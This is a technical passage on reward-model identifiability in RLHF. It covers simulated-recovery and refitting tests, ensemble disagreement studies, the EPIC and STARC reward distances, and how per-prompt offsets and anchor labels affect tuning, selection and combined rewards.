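For example, let A, B, C and F have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1. One design compares A with B, B with C, and C with F. The other leaves out B–C, and a very weak penalty pulls the scores towards zero. Without that comparison, the penalty centres A–B and C–F separately on zero, so the fitted scores approach 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the centred scores.

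| Labels per pair | Error with B–C | Error without B–C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 1.01 |
| 400 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 1,600 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

Quadrupling the number of labels halves the error in the connected design but barely reduces it in the other design. A neural network's error may fall more slowly, which makes a plateau harder to recognise. Training on the exact probabilities $\sigma(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y'))$ instead of random labels avoids this problem, because it is equivalent to having unlimited labels on every training pair. Any remaining error comes from missing comparisons or from the training procedure, and training longer with a weaker penalty reduces only the error from the training procedure.

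Adding new prompts is a different experiment because, if the model shares features between prompts, the new ones may constrain directions that the old pairs left undetermined. If the refitted models then differ less, this shows that more data of the same kind would help, but not that the existing pairs were sufficient for recovery.

The test result also depends on the choice of $r^*$. In the earlier example where every compared response cites a source, a model whose weight on sources starts at zero will seem to recover any $r^*$ that ignores sources. So it's worth repeating the test with a reward that depends strongly on any feature the connectivity check found to be weakly covered.

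### Refitting on the real labels

Simulated labels follow Bradley-Terry by construction, so they can test the pairs and the training procedure but not whether the labellers follow Bradley-Terry. The refitting test uses the real labels. We train several models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and batch order. We then repeat this with other base models. If the models have the same held-out loss, to within its standard error, we compare their margins on pairs that the data cover well and pairs that they cover badly.

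One way to sort the pairs is to use a fixed embedding $\phi$ and the matrix $\Sigma_P$ from the rank check. For a pair with feature difference $v = \phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y')$, compute

$$h = v^\top(\Sigma_P + \varepsilon I)^{-1}v,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse finite. A large $h$ means poor coverage. Suppose labellers compare A, B and C equally often, and G is the response that is as correct as A but cites no source. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $h$ is 0.5 for A over B and 100 for A over G.

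Models that differ only in their weight on citing a source have the same loss on comparisons among A, B and C but disagree about A and G. This disagreement, at equal held-out loss, shows that the data are insufficient to determine how A and G compare. The losses must be equal because a model that fits badly will disagree with a good one even when the data are sufficient.

Agreement between refitted models is much weaker evidence. If training includes a weak penalty on large weights, every refit ends up with zero weight on citing a source. The penalty therefore makes all the models agree that A and G are equally good, even if labellers strongly prefer A. Models with the same architecture and pretraining can also agree because they share biases that are less visible.

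Changing the seed also leaves the noise in the labels unchanged, so comparing seeds doesn't measure sampling error. Logistic regression with a finite best fit reaches the same answer from every starting point, whether it has 20 labels or 20,000. Refitting on random resamples of the prompts as well would include sampling error in the comparison.

### How much do reward models disagree?

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran an early large version of this test at Google. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed. They fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. At the largest size, the mean held-out accuracy was 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% on assistant dialogue, with standard deviations of only 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points.

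The models agreed much less on which new response was best. Given 16 candidates, two models with different pretraining seeds scored different ones highest more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. That figure alone may exaggerate the disagreement, because a tiny change in scores can change the top candidate when several are nearly tied.

Eisenstein and colleagues found stronger evidence by comparing scores. They took the response that one reward model scored highest and scored it with the others. We would expect the others to score it lower, since a model's highest-scoring response is often one that it overrates. Models with a different pretraining seed from the first model scored it significantly lower than models with the same seed did. Models that share pretraining therefore share some of their errors, so agreement between them overstates how much the data determine the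 reward.

Training a policy increased the disagreement between reward models. On the summary task, Eisenstein and colleagues regularly sampled five responses per prompt during reinforcement learning and compared how the reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining seeds. The policy had moved towards responses unlike those in the preference data, where we expect poor coverage. But they measured accuracy, not margins, on pairs sorted by coverage, so we can't tell from the study how much of the disagreement comes from missing comparisons.

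Even the models with different pretraining seeds shared errors. Policies tuned for summary quality with ensembles of these models still wrote overlong summaries, and assistants trained with such ensembles still overused stock answer formats. A shared error doesn't prove that the data failed to determine the reward, because the labellers may have favoured long summaries.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) examined margins directly in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. They fine-tuned the small language model Gemma-2B-IT on a mixture of eight open preference datasets, with a final layer, or head, that outputs a reward. They then froze the rest of the network, added nine more heads and trained all ten in parallel. On four categories of the RewardBench benchmark, the variance of the preferred response's score across the ten heads averaged above 4, a standard deviation of about 2.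 The margins also varied substantially across heads, whereas they would have had zero variance if the heads had differed only by offsets.

This rules out offsets as the whole explanation, but two others remain. One is scale, since a head with margins of 1, 1 and 2 and a head with margins of 2, 2 and 4 also disagree when disagreement is measured by variance. The other is unfinished training. All ten heads are linear functions of the same features and minimise the same convex loss, so with enough training they should agree on every margin for which the data determine a finite value. Banerjee and colleagues trained the ensemble for 2,060 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001, so the optimiser could move each weight by only about 0.02, roughly the size of the random starting weights in a typical layer this wide. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in the starting weights.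 Measuring it at several checkpoints would show whether it shrinks with training.

A single reward model can also be inconsistent. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines models that reverse a preference when the responses are reworded but keep their meaning. Reworded pairs are also useful test cases for refitting, because the original labels may barely constrain how a model scores them.

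### Comparing two models fairly

Centring reward models' scores on the same responses to each prompt before comparing them prevents offsets from counting as disagreement. For example, the rewards (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) are equivalent, but A's scores of 2 and 7 have a sample variance of 12.5. Offsets therefore affect training methods that use this variance to measure uncertainty. Banerjee and colleagues strengthen the KL penalty where their heads' raw scores vary most, so heads that differ only in their offset for a prompt would make the policy needlessly more cautious on that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid the problem by penalising the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps the models' offsets close together.

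Next, separate differences in scale from all other differences. If $u$ and $v$ are now the centred scores of two models, let $k = \sum uv / \sum u^2$. Then

$$\sum (v-u)^2 = (k-1)^2\sum u^2 + \sum (v-ku)^2.$$

The first term on the right is the disagreement about scale, and the second is what remains after rescaling. For the rewards (2, 1, 0) and (14, 12, 10), the centred scores are (1, 0, −1) and (2, 0, −2). Here $k = 2$, the second term is zero and the correlation is perfect, so the rewards are equal up to scale and shift. They are not equal up to a shift alone, because the first gives A a 73.1% chance of beating B and the second gives it an 88.1% chance.

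They also have the same accuracy, but their held-out loss differs. If the first is correct and labellers compare the three pairs equally often, its loss is 0.510 and the other's is 0.608.

Most datasets have two responses per prompt, and the correlation within such a prompt is always 1 or −1 unless one of the models gives both responses the same reward. The sums in the correlation therefore have to run over many prompts. Calculating them separately for well-covered and poorly covered pairs also helps, because when few pairs are poorly covered, the average can hide a large disagreement on them.

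### EPIC and STARC

Researchers have also developed distances between reward functions for tasks with several steps, where potential shaping can change the rewards of individual steps without changing which policy is best. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first replaces each reward $R$ with

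$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are independent random states and $A$ is a random action. Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from $R(s,a,s')$, but it also subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the average reward in state $s$, which the formula takes away, so the two changes cancel. The other terms remove $\Phi(s')$ and any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of steps, and the distance is

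$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) states that EPIC is invariant to scale, shift and shaping.

When a single response ends the task, we can set $\gamma = 0$. The formula then subtracts the average reward for the prompt, so EPIC reduces to centring the rewards and then correlating them. The average should be over responses written for that prompt, because drawing actions without regard to the prompt would include answers to other prompts, which the reward model may score unreliably. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises the same objection for multi-step tasks, where EPIC can evaluate a learned reward on steps outside its training distribution.

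*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that also ignore reward differences which average out over an action's possible outcomes. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 3 for the two outcomes have the same average as rewards of 2 and 2, so every policy has the same expected return under both. The STARC distance between these rewards is zero, while the EPIC distance can be positive.

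To compute a STARC distance, one removes shaping and this redistribution between outcomes, divides each reward by its size and measures the distance between the results. One way to do the first step is to choose any fixed policy $\pi$, with expected future return $V^\pi(s)$ from state $s$, and use

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ is now drawn from the states that the action can lead to. For single responses, this again subtracts the prompt's mean.

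A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in the given environment. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst loss from using one reward in place of the other, relative to the range of returns available. EPIC gives neither bound on this relative loss. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same normalisation.

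Distances estimated from samples need a baseline. In a simulated robot-arm task, the STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite reward, so the order was right, but noise had inflated the smaller distances. The baseline also depends on the version of STARC. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) puts almost all reward functions at a distance of about 0.5 on its version. It is therefore sensible to report the result alongside the distances for an equivalent copy and for randomly shuffled scores.

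### Differences that a small distance can hide

Both distances discard scale. The following table compares several rewards for A, B and C with (2, 1, 0), weighting the three responses equally.

| Reward | Correlation after centring | EPIC distance | Probability that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 6, 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.731 |
| 14, 12, 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.881 |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.525 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.269 |

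Scale also matters for training with a fixed KL penalty. In the earlier DPO example, replacing (2, 1, 0) with (14, 12, 10) would raise the best policy's probability of producing A from 66.5% to 86.7%.

The distance can also be small when the fitted reward is badly wrong about a rare response. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 responses whose true scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A fitted reward scores all of them correctly except one, which it scores at 4 instead of −2. The EPIC distance is only about 0.09. But the best true score is probably a little above 3, so a policy that maximises the fitted reward chooses the bad response, whose true score is about 5 points below the best.

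Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on such losses that is proportional to a factor $K$, which is large when the policy concentrates on responses that are rare in the distribution used for the comparison. In this example $K$ is 1,000 and the bound is over 1,000 points, too loose to be useful. Sampling responses from the trained policy as well as from the preference dataset makes the comparison more likely to include the error.

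Gleave and colleagues also suggest using distances to cluster reward models when the true reward is unknown. They argue that larger clusters are more likely to be correct because several methods reached a similar result. This argument is reasonable when the models differ in their methods and data. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that models differing only in their fine-tuning seed share errors, so a cluster of such models is much weaker evidence.

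### A short protocol

1. Run the simulated-recovery test on the real pairs with at least two known rewards. Report the slope and the scatter with the original number of labels, with four and sixteen times as many, and with exact probabilities.
2. Refit on the real labels with several seeds, several base models and resampled prompts. Report each model's held-out loss with its standard error, and continue some runs to see whether the disagreement shrinks.
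3. Compare the models on identical responses, including some from the policy that will use the reward. Centre the scores by prompt, then report the scale factor $k$ and the disagreement that remains after rescaling, separately for well-covered and poorly covered pairs.
4. If you report EPIC or STARC, include the baselines and the scale factor.

A plateau in the scatter counts against identification up to a prompt offset if it persists with longer training and a weaker penalty. A disagreement between fully trained models with equal held-out loss also counts against it if the disagreement is larger than resampling the prompts would explain. If rescaling removes the disagreement, only the scale is in doubt. If none of these problems appears, the data have passed the test for the rewards, models and responses tried, but a bias shared by all the models could still have produced the agreement.

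## Deciding whether the constant matters, and fixing it

A reward model that passes all the checks so far still has a free constant for every prompt. Skalse and colleagues count an ambiguity as harmless in a particular use if every reward that the data allow gives the same result there. The prompt constants are therefore harmless if adding any $c(x)$ to $r(x,y)$ leaves the result unchanged.

### Uses in which the offset cancels

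Reward models are most often used to tune a language model for high reward with a KL penalty. The best policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, as in the derivation of DPO. Adding $c(x)$ to every reward multiplies this expression by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The offset also preserves the ranking of all policies, because it adds the same amount, the average of $c(x)$ over prompts, to each policy's expected reward. Skalse and colleagues recommend preserving the whole ranking where possible, since reinforcement learning often stops short of the best policy.

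The offset can still slow training. A basic policy-gradient method samples a response $y$ from the policy. It then estimates the gradient for A's score by multiplying $r(x,y)$ by $1 - \pi(A \mid x)$ if $y$ is A, and by $-\pi(A \mid x)$ otherwise. If the policy produces A, B and C equally often, the average estimate is 0.33 for rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and also for rewards of 7, 6 and 5. But the standard deviation is 0.72 for the first set of rewards and 3.07 for the second, so the second set requires about 18 times as many samples for the same precision.

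Subtracting the policy's average reward on the prompt removes the offset and lowers the standard deviation to 0.27 in both cases. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) approximates this by sampling a group of $K$ responses to each prompt and subtracting the group's mean:

$$\big(r(x,y_i) + c(x)\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(r(x,y_j) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r(x,y_j).$$

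The standard version then divides by the group's standard deviation, which also removes the scale. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and so do rewards of 14, 12 and 10 or of 0.02, 0.01 and 0. A prompt whose responses barely differ in reward therefore has as much influence as any other.

In best-of-$N$ selection, adding $c(x)$ to the scores of all $N$ responses can't change which response scores highest. However, a variant that stops generating once a score passes a fixed target depends on $c(x)$.

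Offsets also cancel when developers compare two policies on the same prompts. Khorasani and colleagues, for example, score two models' responses to each prompt and report the mean difference. If the two models had answered different sets of prompts, the difference in their mean scores would include the difference between the two sets' mean offsets.

### Uses in which it does not cancel

Which responses pass a fixed acceptance threshold depends on the offset, and so does any ranking across prompts. In the earlier two-prompt example, the rewards (2, 1, 0, 3, 0) and (7, 6, 5, 1, −2) are equivalent, but a developer who keeps the two highest-scoring responses for further training would keep D and A under the first and A and B under the second. Keeping the best response to each prompt would select A and D in both cases.

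Combining several rewards can also make the offset matter. Suppose one reward model scores helpfulness and another scores safety.

| | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Safety | 0 | 1.2 | 2 | |
| Sum | 2 | 2.2 | 2 | B |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |
| Minimum, after adding 5 to helpfulness | 0 | 1.2 | 2 | C |
| Minimum, after adding 5 to safety | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |

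The sum favours B whatever the offsets, because an offset in either reward adds the same amount to all three totals. The minimum can favour any of the three, depending on offsets that the comparisons don't determine. Multiplying the two rewards or taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models has the same problem. The sum is still sensitive to scale. Doubling the helpfulness scores changes the totals to 4, 3.2 and 2, which makes A the best.

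| Use | Unknown prompt offsets | Unknown scale |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning with a fixed KL penalty | Cancel | Changes the policy |
| Best-of-$N$ selection | Cancel | Cancels |
| Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation | Cancel | Cancels |
| Mean difference between two policies on the same prompts | Cancel | Changes the size but not the sign |
| Fixed acceptance threshold | Matter | Matters |
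| Ranking across prompts | Matter | Cancels if all prompts share the scale |
| Weighted sum of rewards | Cancel | Matters if each reward has its own scale |
| Minimum of several rewards | Matter | Matters if each reward has its own scale |

### A constant paid at every step

In tasks with several steps, adding a constant to each step's reward can change which choice is best, a problem Knox and colleagues encountered in their grid worlds. If two routes reach a goal in 5 and 10 steps, with a reward of −1 per step, adding $c$ to each step's reward gives returns of $5(c-1)$ and $10(c-1)$. The short route is 5 points better when $c = 0$, but the long route is better once $c$ exceeds 1.

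Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step can change the best policy, even though potential shaping never does. With a discount rate $\gamma$ below 1, a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state would add exactly $c$ to each step. But the potential has to be zero once the task has ended, so shaping adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the final step instead. This larger amount makes up for the later constants that the agent misses by finishing, whereas adding only $c$ does not.

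Giving every episode the same length has a similar effect. Suppose each episode lasts 10 steps, and an agent that reaches the goal early waits there with a reward of 0 per step. If we add 2 to the reward at every step, including the waiting steps, the short route returns $5 \times 1 + 5 \times 2 = 15$ and the long route returns 10, so the short route is still 5 points better.

The constant can matter when a reward model scores each step of a solution and the developer adds up the scores, because a constant added to every step favours longer or shorter solutions. A model that scores a complete response once doesn't have this problem.

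### Using the reward in a different environment

A harmless ambiguity in the reward can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, and someone learns the reward by watching which actions an expert chooses. The expert's choices depend only on the action's average reward, so outcome rewards of 2 and 2 fit those choices as well as −13 and 17. If the first outcome's probability rises to 90% in a new environment, the average is still 2 under the first pair of rewards but −10 under the second.

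Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcome probabilities change in the new environment, then for any target value, some reward function that fits the training data gives the action that average reward there. The theorem covers data that depend only on each action's long-run value, such as an expert's choices. Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories reveal more, because labellers see which outcome occurred, but these comparisons still don't constrain the rewards of steps that never occurred in training.

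### Conventions that choose a constant

If a use depends on the offset, a normalisation can set it by convention but cannot identify it. Economists who infer rewards from people's actions often set the reward of one reference action to zero in every state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) generalises this convention by fixing the average reward under a reference policy. When each choice ends the task, the freedom that these conventions remove is the prompt offset.

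Van der Laan and colleagues also show that the logarithm of the agent's choice probabilities can be used in place of the reward. If an agent chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the logarithms are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Always choosing A is worth 1 more than choosing uniformly at random, as it is under rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Differences in value between policies can therefore be calculated without normalising the reward.

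Language-model developers have several conventions for fixing the constant. The table applies them to the five responses from the two-prompt example. Under each convention, the two equivalent rewards give the same normalised scores.

| Convention | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of zero for each prompt | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Reference answers B and E at zero | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
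| Reference answers B and D at zero | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Weak penalty on the squared sum of each compared pair | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

D scores higher than A in three rows and lower in the other, although the preference data are the same in all four. None of the conventions makes scores comparable across prompts.

If each prompt's mean score is set to zero, the scores also depend on which responses are in the sample. Adding response F, with a reward of −1, lowers the first prompt's mean reward and raises A's score from 1 to 1.5, the same as D's. If a reference answer's score is set to zero instead, each score measures improvement over that answer, so scores from different prompts are comparable only if the reference answers are equally good.

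Eisenstein and colleagues kept their ensemble's offsets close together by penalising the sum of the two scores in each comparison. The offset this produces depends on which pairs labellers compare. Suppose response A should score one point above B, and B one point above C. If labellers compare A with B and with C, but never B with C, the scores become 0.75, −0.25 and −1.25. When a prompt has only two responses, their scores can always be exact opposites, so the penalty needn't affect the margin. When labellers compare all three pairs of A, B and C, the sums A + B, A + C and B + C can all be zero only if all three scores are zero, so a strong penalty also shrinks the margins.

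A convention can carry information if there is a reason to believe it. Van der Laan and colleagues give the example of an outside option whose immediate reward is reasonably zero. A developer might similarly give an empty response a score of zero for every prompt. But this assumes that saying nothing is equally good in each case, which seems wrong when one prompt describes a medical emergency and another asks for a joke.

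Changing how the reward model is used is often easier than finding the constant. For instance, a developer could accept a new response only if it scores at least 1 above the current system's answer to the same prompt. This rule depends on the difference between two scores, so ordinary comparisons are enough, provided that they connect the two responses. The rule doesn't establish whether either answer is good enough to send, which requires information about single responses.

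### One threshold, then two

The simplest anchor is a label for whether a response meets an acceptable standard. Suppose labellers accept a response with probability $\sigma(r(x,y) - \tau)$, as if they were comparing it with an imaginary response whose reward is the standard $\tau$. If they accept A 73.1% of the time, A's reward is 1 above the standard. The known margins then put B at the standard and C 1 below it, so one anchored response per prompt is enough to fix the offset. Anchoring B and C as well would test the assumption, because labellers should accept them 50% and 26.9% of the time.

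This illustrates a general result of Skalse and colleagues. Combining two data sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than either alone if neither determines everything that the other does. Acceptance labels on A give its level but no information about B, while comparisons give only the margin of A over B.

When the amount of noise is also unknown, one threshold isn't enough. Fang and colleagues solve this for their Gaussian reward model, in which the utility of a response has mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. They use two thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, and let $q_k$ be the probability that the utility is at least $\tau_k$. With $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function, their Proposition 2 gives

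$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

Suppose a response has $r = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, and the thresholds are −1 and 1. It passes the lower threshold with probability $\Phi(1.5) = 93.3\%$ and the upper one with probability $\Phi(-0.5) = 30.9\%$. Inverting $\Phi$ recovers $z_1 = 1.5$ and $z_2 = -0.5$, so $s = 2/(z_1 - z_2) = 1$ and $r = -1 + s z_1 = 0.5$. The lower threshold alone couldn't distinguish this response from one with $r = 2$ and $s = 2$, which also passes it 93.3% of the time but passes the upper threshold 69.1% of the time.

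The two thresholds fix the zero and unit of the reward scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for a thermometer. If the developer set them to 0 and 10 instead of −1 and 1, the same labels would give $r = 7.5$ and $s = 5$. The method therefore assumes that each threshold represents the same quality for every prompt. If labellers expect more from answers to easy questions, the thresholds vary by prompt, and the rewards again contain an unknown offset for each prompt.

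The thresholds also have to be close to the responses. With 100 labels at each threshold, the standard errors in this example are about 0.12 for $r$ and 0.11 for $s$. A response with $r = 4$ and $s = 1$ would pass the upper threshold 99.9% of the time and the lower one almost always, so we would learn little from 100 labels except that the response is good.

### Testing anchor guidance

Fang and colleagues train a network with one output for the mean and another for the variance. The loss is the usual comparison loss plus a weight $\lambda$ times an anchor loss, which measures how well the model predicts whether each response falls below both thresholds, between them or above both. Their bound on the combined error in $r$ and $s$ shrinks at a rate that depends on the size of the smaller dataset, so many comparisons can't make up for very few anchors.

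They first tested the method on simulated data with a known reward and noise level. Prompts and responses were random lists of ten numbers. They used 10,000 training examples and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. The paper gives the number of votes per comparison as 5 in one place and 10 in another. The two-anchor model recovered both the mean and the standard deviation better than the Gaussian model trained on comparisons alone. It improved with more anchor labels and still did better than the Gaussian model when they added errors to those labels. The anchors came from the true utilities, so the experiment supports the theory under its own assumptions.

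For the experiments on real preference data, Fang and colleagues derived the anchor labels from model scores rather than human labels. The scores came from a Skywork reward model, or from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash acting as judges. They placed the two thresholds at a low and a high quantile of the scores. The table shows accuracy on the RewardBench and PPE-P benchmarks for models based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

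| Training method | RewardBench, trained on MultiPref | RewardBench, trained on HelpSteer3 | PPE-P, trained on HelpSteer3 | PPE-P, trained on PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, share of votes | 71.7% | 79.4% | 60.9% | 59.2% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% | 60.3% | 59.5% |
| Gaussian, comparisons only | 73.2% | 78.7% | 60.3% | 59.5% |
| Two anchors, Skywork | 82.1% | 82.7% | 63.0% | 61.2% |
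| Two anchors, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.4% | 79.9% | 61.4% | 60.7% |
| Two anchors, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% | 61.4% | 60.8% |

The anchored models are ahead in all four columns, but not in every comparison. On PPE-P after training on MultiPref, Bradley-Terry with vote shares scored 59.3%, compared with 58.2% for anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to select responses from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and to train it, then scored the results on 500 held-out prompts with a separate reward model, UltraRM-13b. Anchored models did best in best-of-$N$ selection and remained stable during reinforcement learning, while the Gaussian model and the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels deteriorated quickly during reinforcement learning. Selecting responses by a low quantile of their utility, such as $r - 1.28s$, worked better than selecting by a high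 quantile, which suggests the learned $s$ contains useful information.

These results show that the extra labels help, but can't show that the models recovered the constant. Benchmark accuracy and best-of-$N$ selection both depend on comparisons within a prompt, so adding the same offset to every response's reward would leave them unchanged. The improvement could come from information about the ranking in the labels, since the Skywork and DeepSeek teachers have learned from far more data than these datasets contain. Training a Bradley-Terry model on the same teachers' rankings would help separate the two explanations.

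The case for identification is also weaker when the labels come from thresholding the scores of another reward model, the teacher. If the teacher was trained on comparisons, its scores have arbitrary prompt offsets, which carry over to the labels. Each score is also a fixed number, so a response always falls on the same side of a threshold. The true $q_1$ and $q_2$ are then 0 or 1, where the formula for $r$ and $s$ fails. A model trained on these labels can still learn intermediate probabilities, but they partly measure how hard the teacher's score is to predict from the text, not how much people disagree. Repeated acceptance labels from people would avoid both problems.

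### Known margins between responses

Anchors can also apply to pairs. In Theorem 4.1, an idealised result, Khorasani and colleagues show that scores of the form (margin − threshold)/$q$ can determine a prompt's noise scale $q$ if the thresholds are known. They determine it exactly when the thresholds around at least one loop of comparisons have a nonzero total, adding each threshold when the loop moves from the first response to the second and subtracting it when the loop moves the other way.

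In the earlier triangle, thresholds of 1, 1 and 1 total 1 and fix the scale, while thresholds of 1, 1 and 2 total 0 and don't. The second set consists of the differences between the numbers $h = (2, 1, 0)$, so for any $a > 0$ one can replace

$$q \to a\,q, \qquad r \to a\,r + (1-a)\,h$$

without changing a single score. For example, rewards of 4, 2 and 0 with $q = 1$ give scores of 1, 1 and 2, and so do rewards of 6, 3 and 0 with $q = 2$.

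A total close to zero is almost as bad. Suppose $q = 2$ and the combined scores around the loop have an error of up to 0.02. Thresholds of 1, 1 and 1 then place $q$ between 1.92 and 2.08, but thresholds of 1, 1 and 1.9 only place it between 1.4 and 3.3.

Two thresholds on the same pair also form a loop. If A's margin over B is 1 and $q = 2$, thresholds of 0 and 1 give scores of 0.5 and 0. Dividing the difference between the thresholds by the difference between the scores gives $1/0.5 = 2$, which is $q$. Labellers would have to say both whether A is better than B and whether it is better by at least one unit, which works only if they know what a unit is. Their answers would fix the scale and the margins but still not the additive constant.

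Khorasani and colleagues caution that most of their prompts have too few pairs for the theorem to justify a separate scale estimate. In the HelpSteer2 training data, 6,764 of 6,765 prompts have only one pair, and no prompt meets the loop condition. In HelpSteer3, 22,112 of 22,756 prompts have only one pair, and 12 meet the condition. These counts exclude one record in each dataset that compares a response with itself.

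Khorasani and colleagues' practical method pools prompts to fit a shared scale function. On 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, the resulting policy scored higher than an ordinary DPO policy 65.3% of the time under a Skywork reward model. With a constant scale, the same method scored higher than ordinary DPO 56.6% of the time. A fitted scale can therefore be useful even if it isn't the true noise scale. They also prove that, without a correction for length, the fitted scale can differ between prompts just because response lengths vary more for some prompts than for others.

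### Absolute ratings

Ratings on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7, supply the missing level only if raters use the scale in the same way for every prompt. Suppose one rater adds 4 to the true rewards and rates A, B and C, while another adds 1 and rates D and E. The ratings are then 6, 5, 4, 4 and 1. A is rated higher than D, although A's true reward is 2 and D's is 3, because the raters' offsets have replaced the prompt offsets.

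Having both people rate A and D solves this problem. The first would give them 6 and 7, the second 3 and 4, and both would put D one point ahead. In a larger dataset, raters and prompts need to form a connected graph, for the same reason that responses do. But overlapping raters can't remove a habit they all share. If everyone rates answers to difficult questions more generously, the ratings measure quality relative to the question.

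Ratings also require assumptions about the boundaries between categories. Khorasani and colleagues note that, in a model of ordered strength labels, letting the spacing between boundaries vary freely by prompt can hide differences in noise. The same applies to quality ratings, and letting all the boundaries shift together from prompt to prompt would also hide the prompt offset. Using ratings therefore requires either assuming that a rating of 5 covers the same range of quality for every prompt or testing this with examples of known quality.

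### Comparisons across prompts

Labellers can also judge whether A answers its prompt better than D answers its own. If the Bradley-Terry model applies to such comparisons, A's 26.9% win rate means that D is one point above A, which fixes the difference between the two prompts' offsets. Linking 33,000 prompts takes at least 32,999 such pairs, or roughly 172,000 if chosen at random. With 100 labels per pair, the standard error of the estimated gap between A and D is about 0.23. Errors accumulate along a chain, and the standard error reaches about 2.3 after 100 similar links, so a network with many short routes is better than one long chain. Once all the prompts are connected, a single unknown constant remains, and anchoring one response would fix it for every prompt.

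This approach assumes that people judge answers to unrelated questions by a common standard, and that they apply it as consistently across prompts as within one. If the noise is twice as large in comparisons across prompts, A beats D 37.8% of the time, and a standard Bradley-Terry fit would estimate the difference between them as 0.5 instead of 1. Adding the log-odds around a loop that crosses between the prompts twice can reveal the problem. With equal noise, the log-odds from A to D, D to E, E to B and B back to A are −1, 3, −1 and −1, which sum to zero. With doubled noise across prompts, they are −0.5, 3, −0.5 and −1, which sum to 1.
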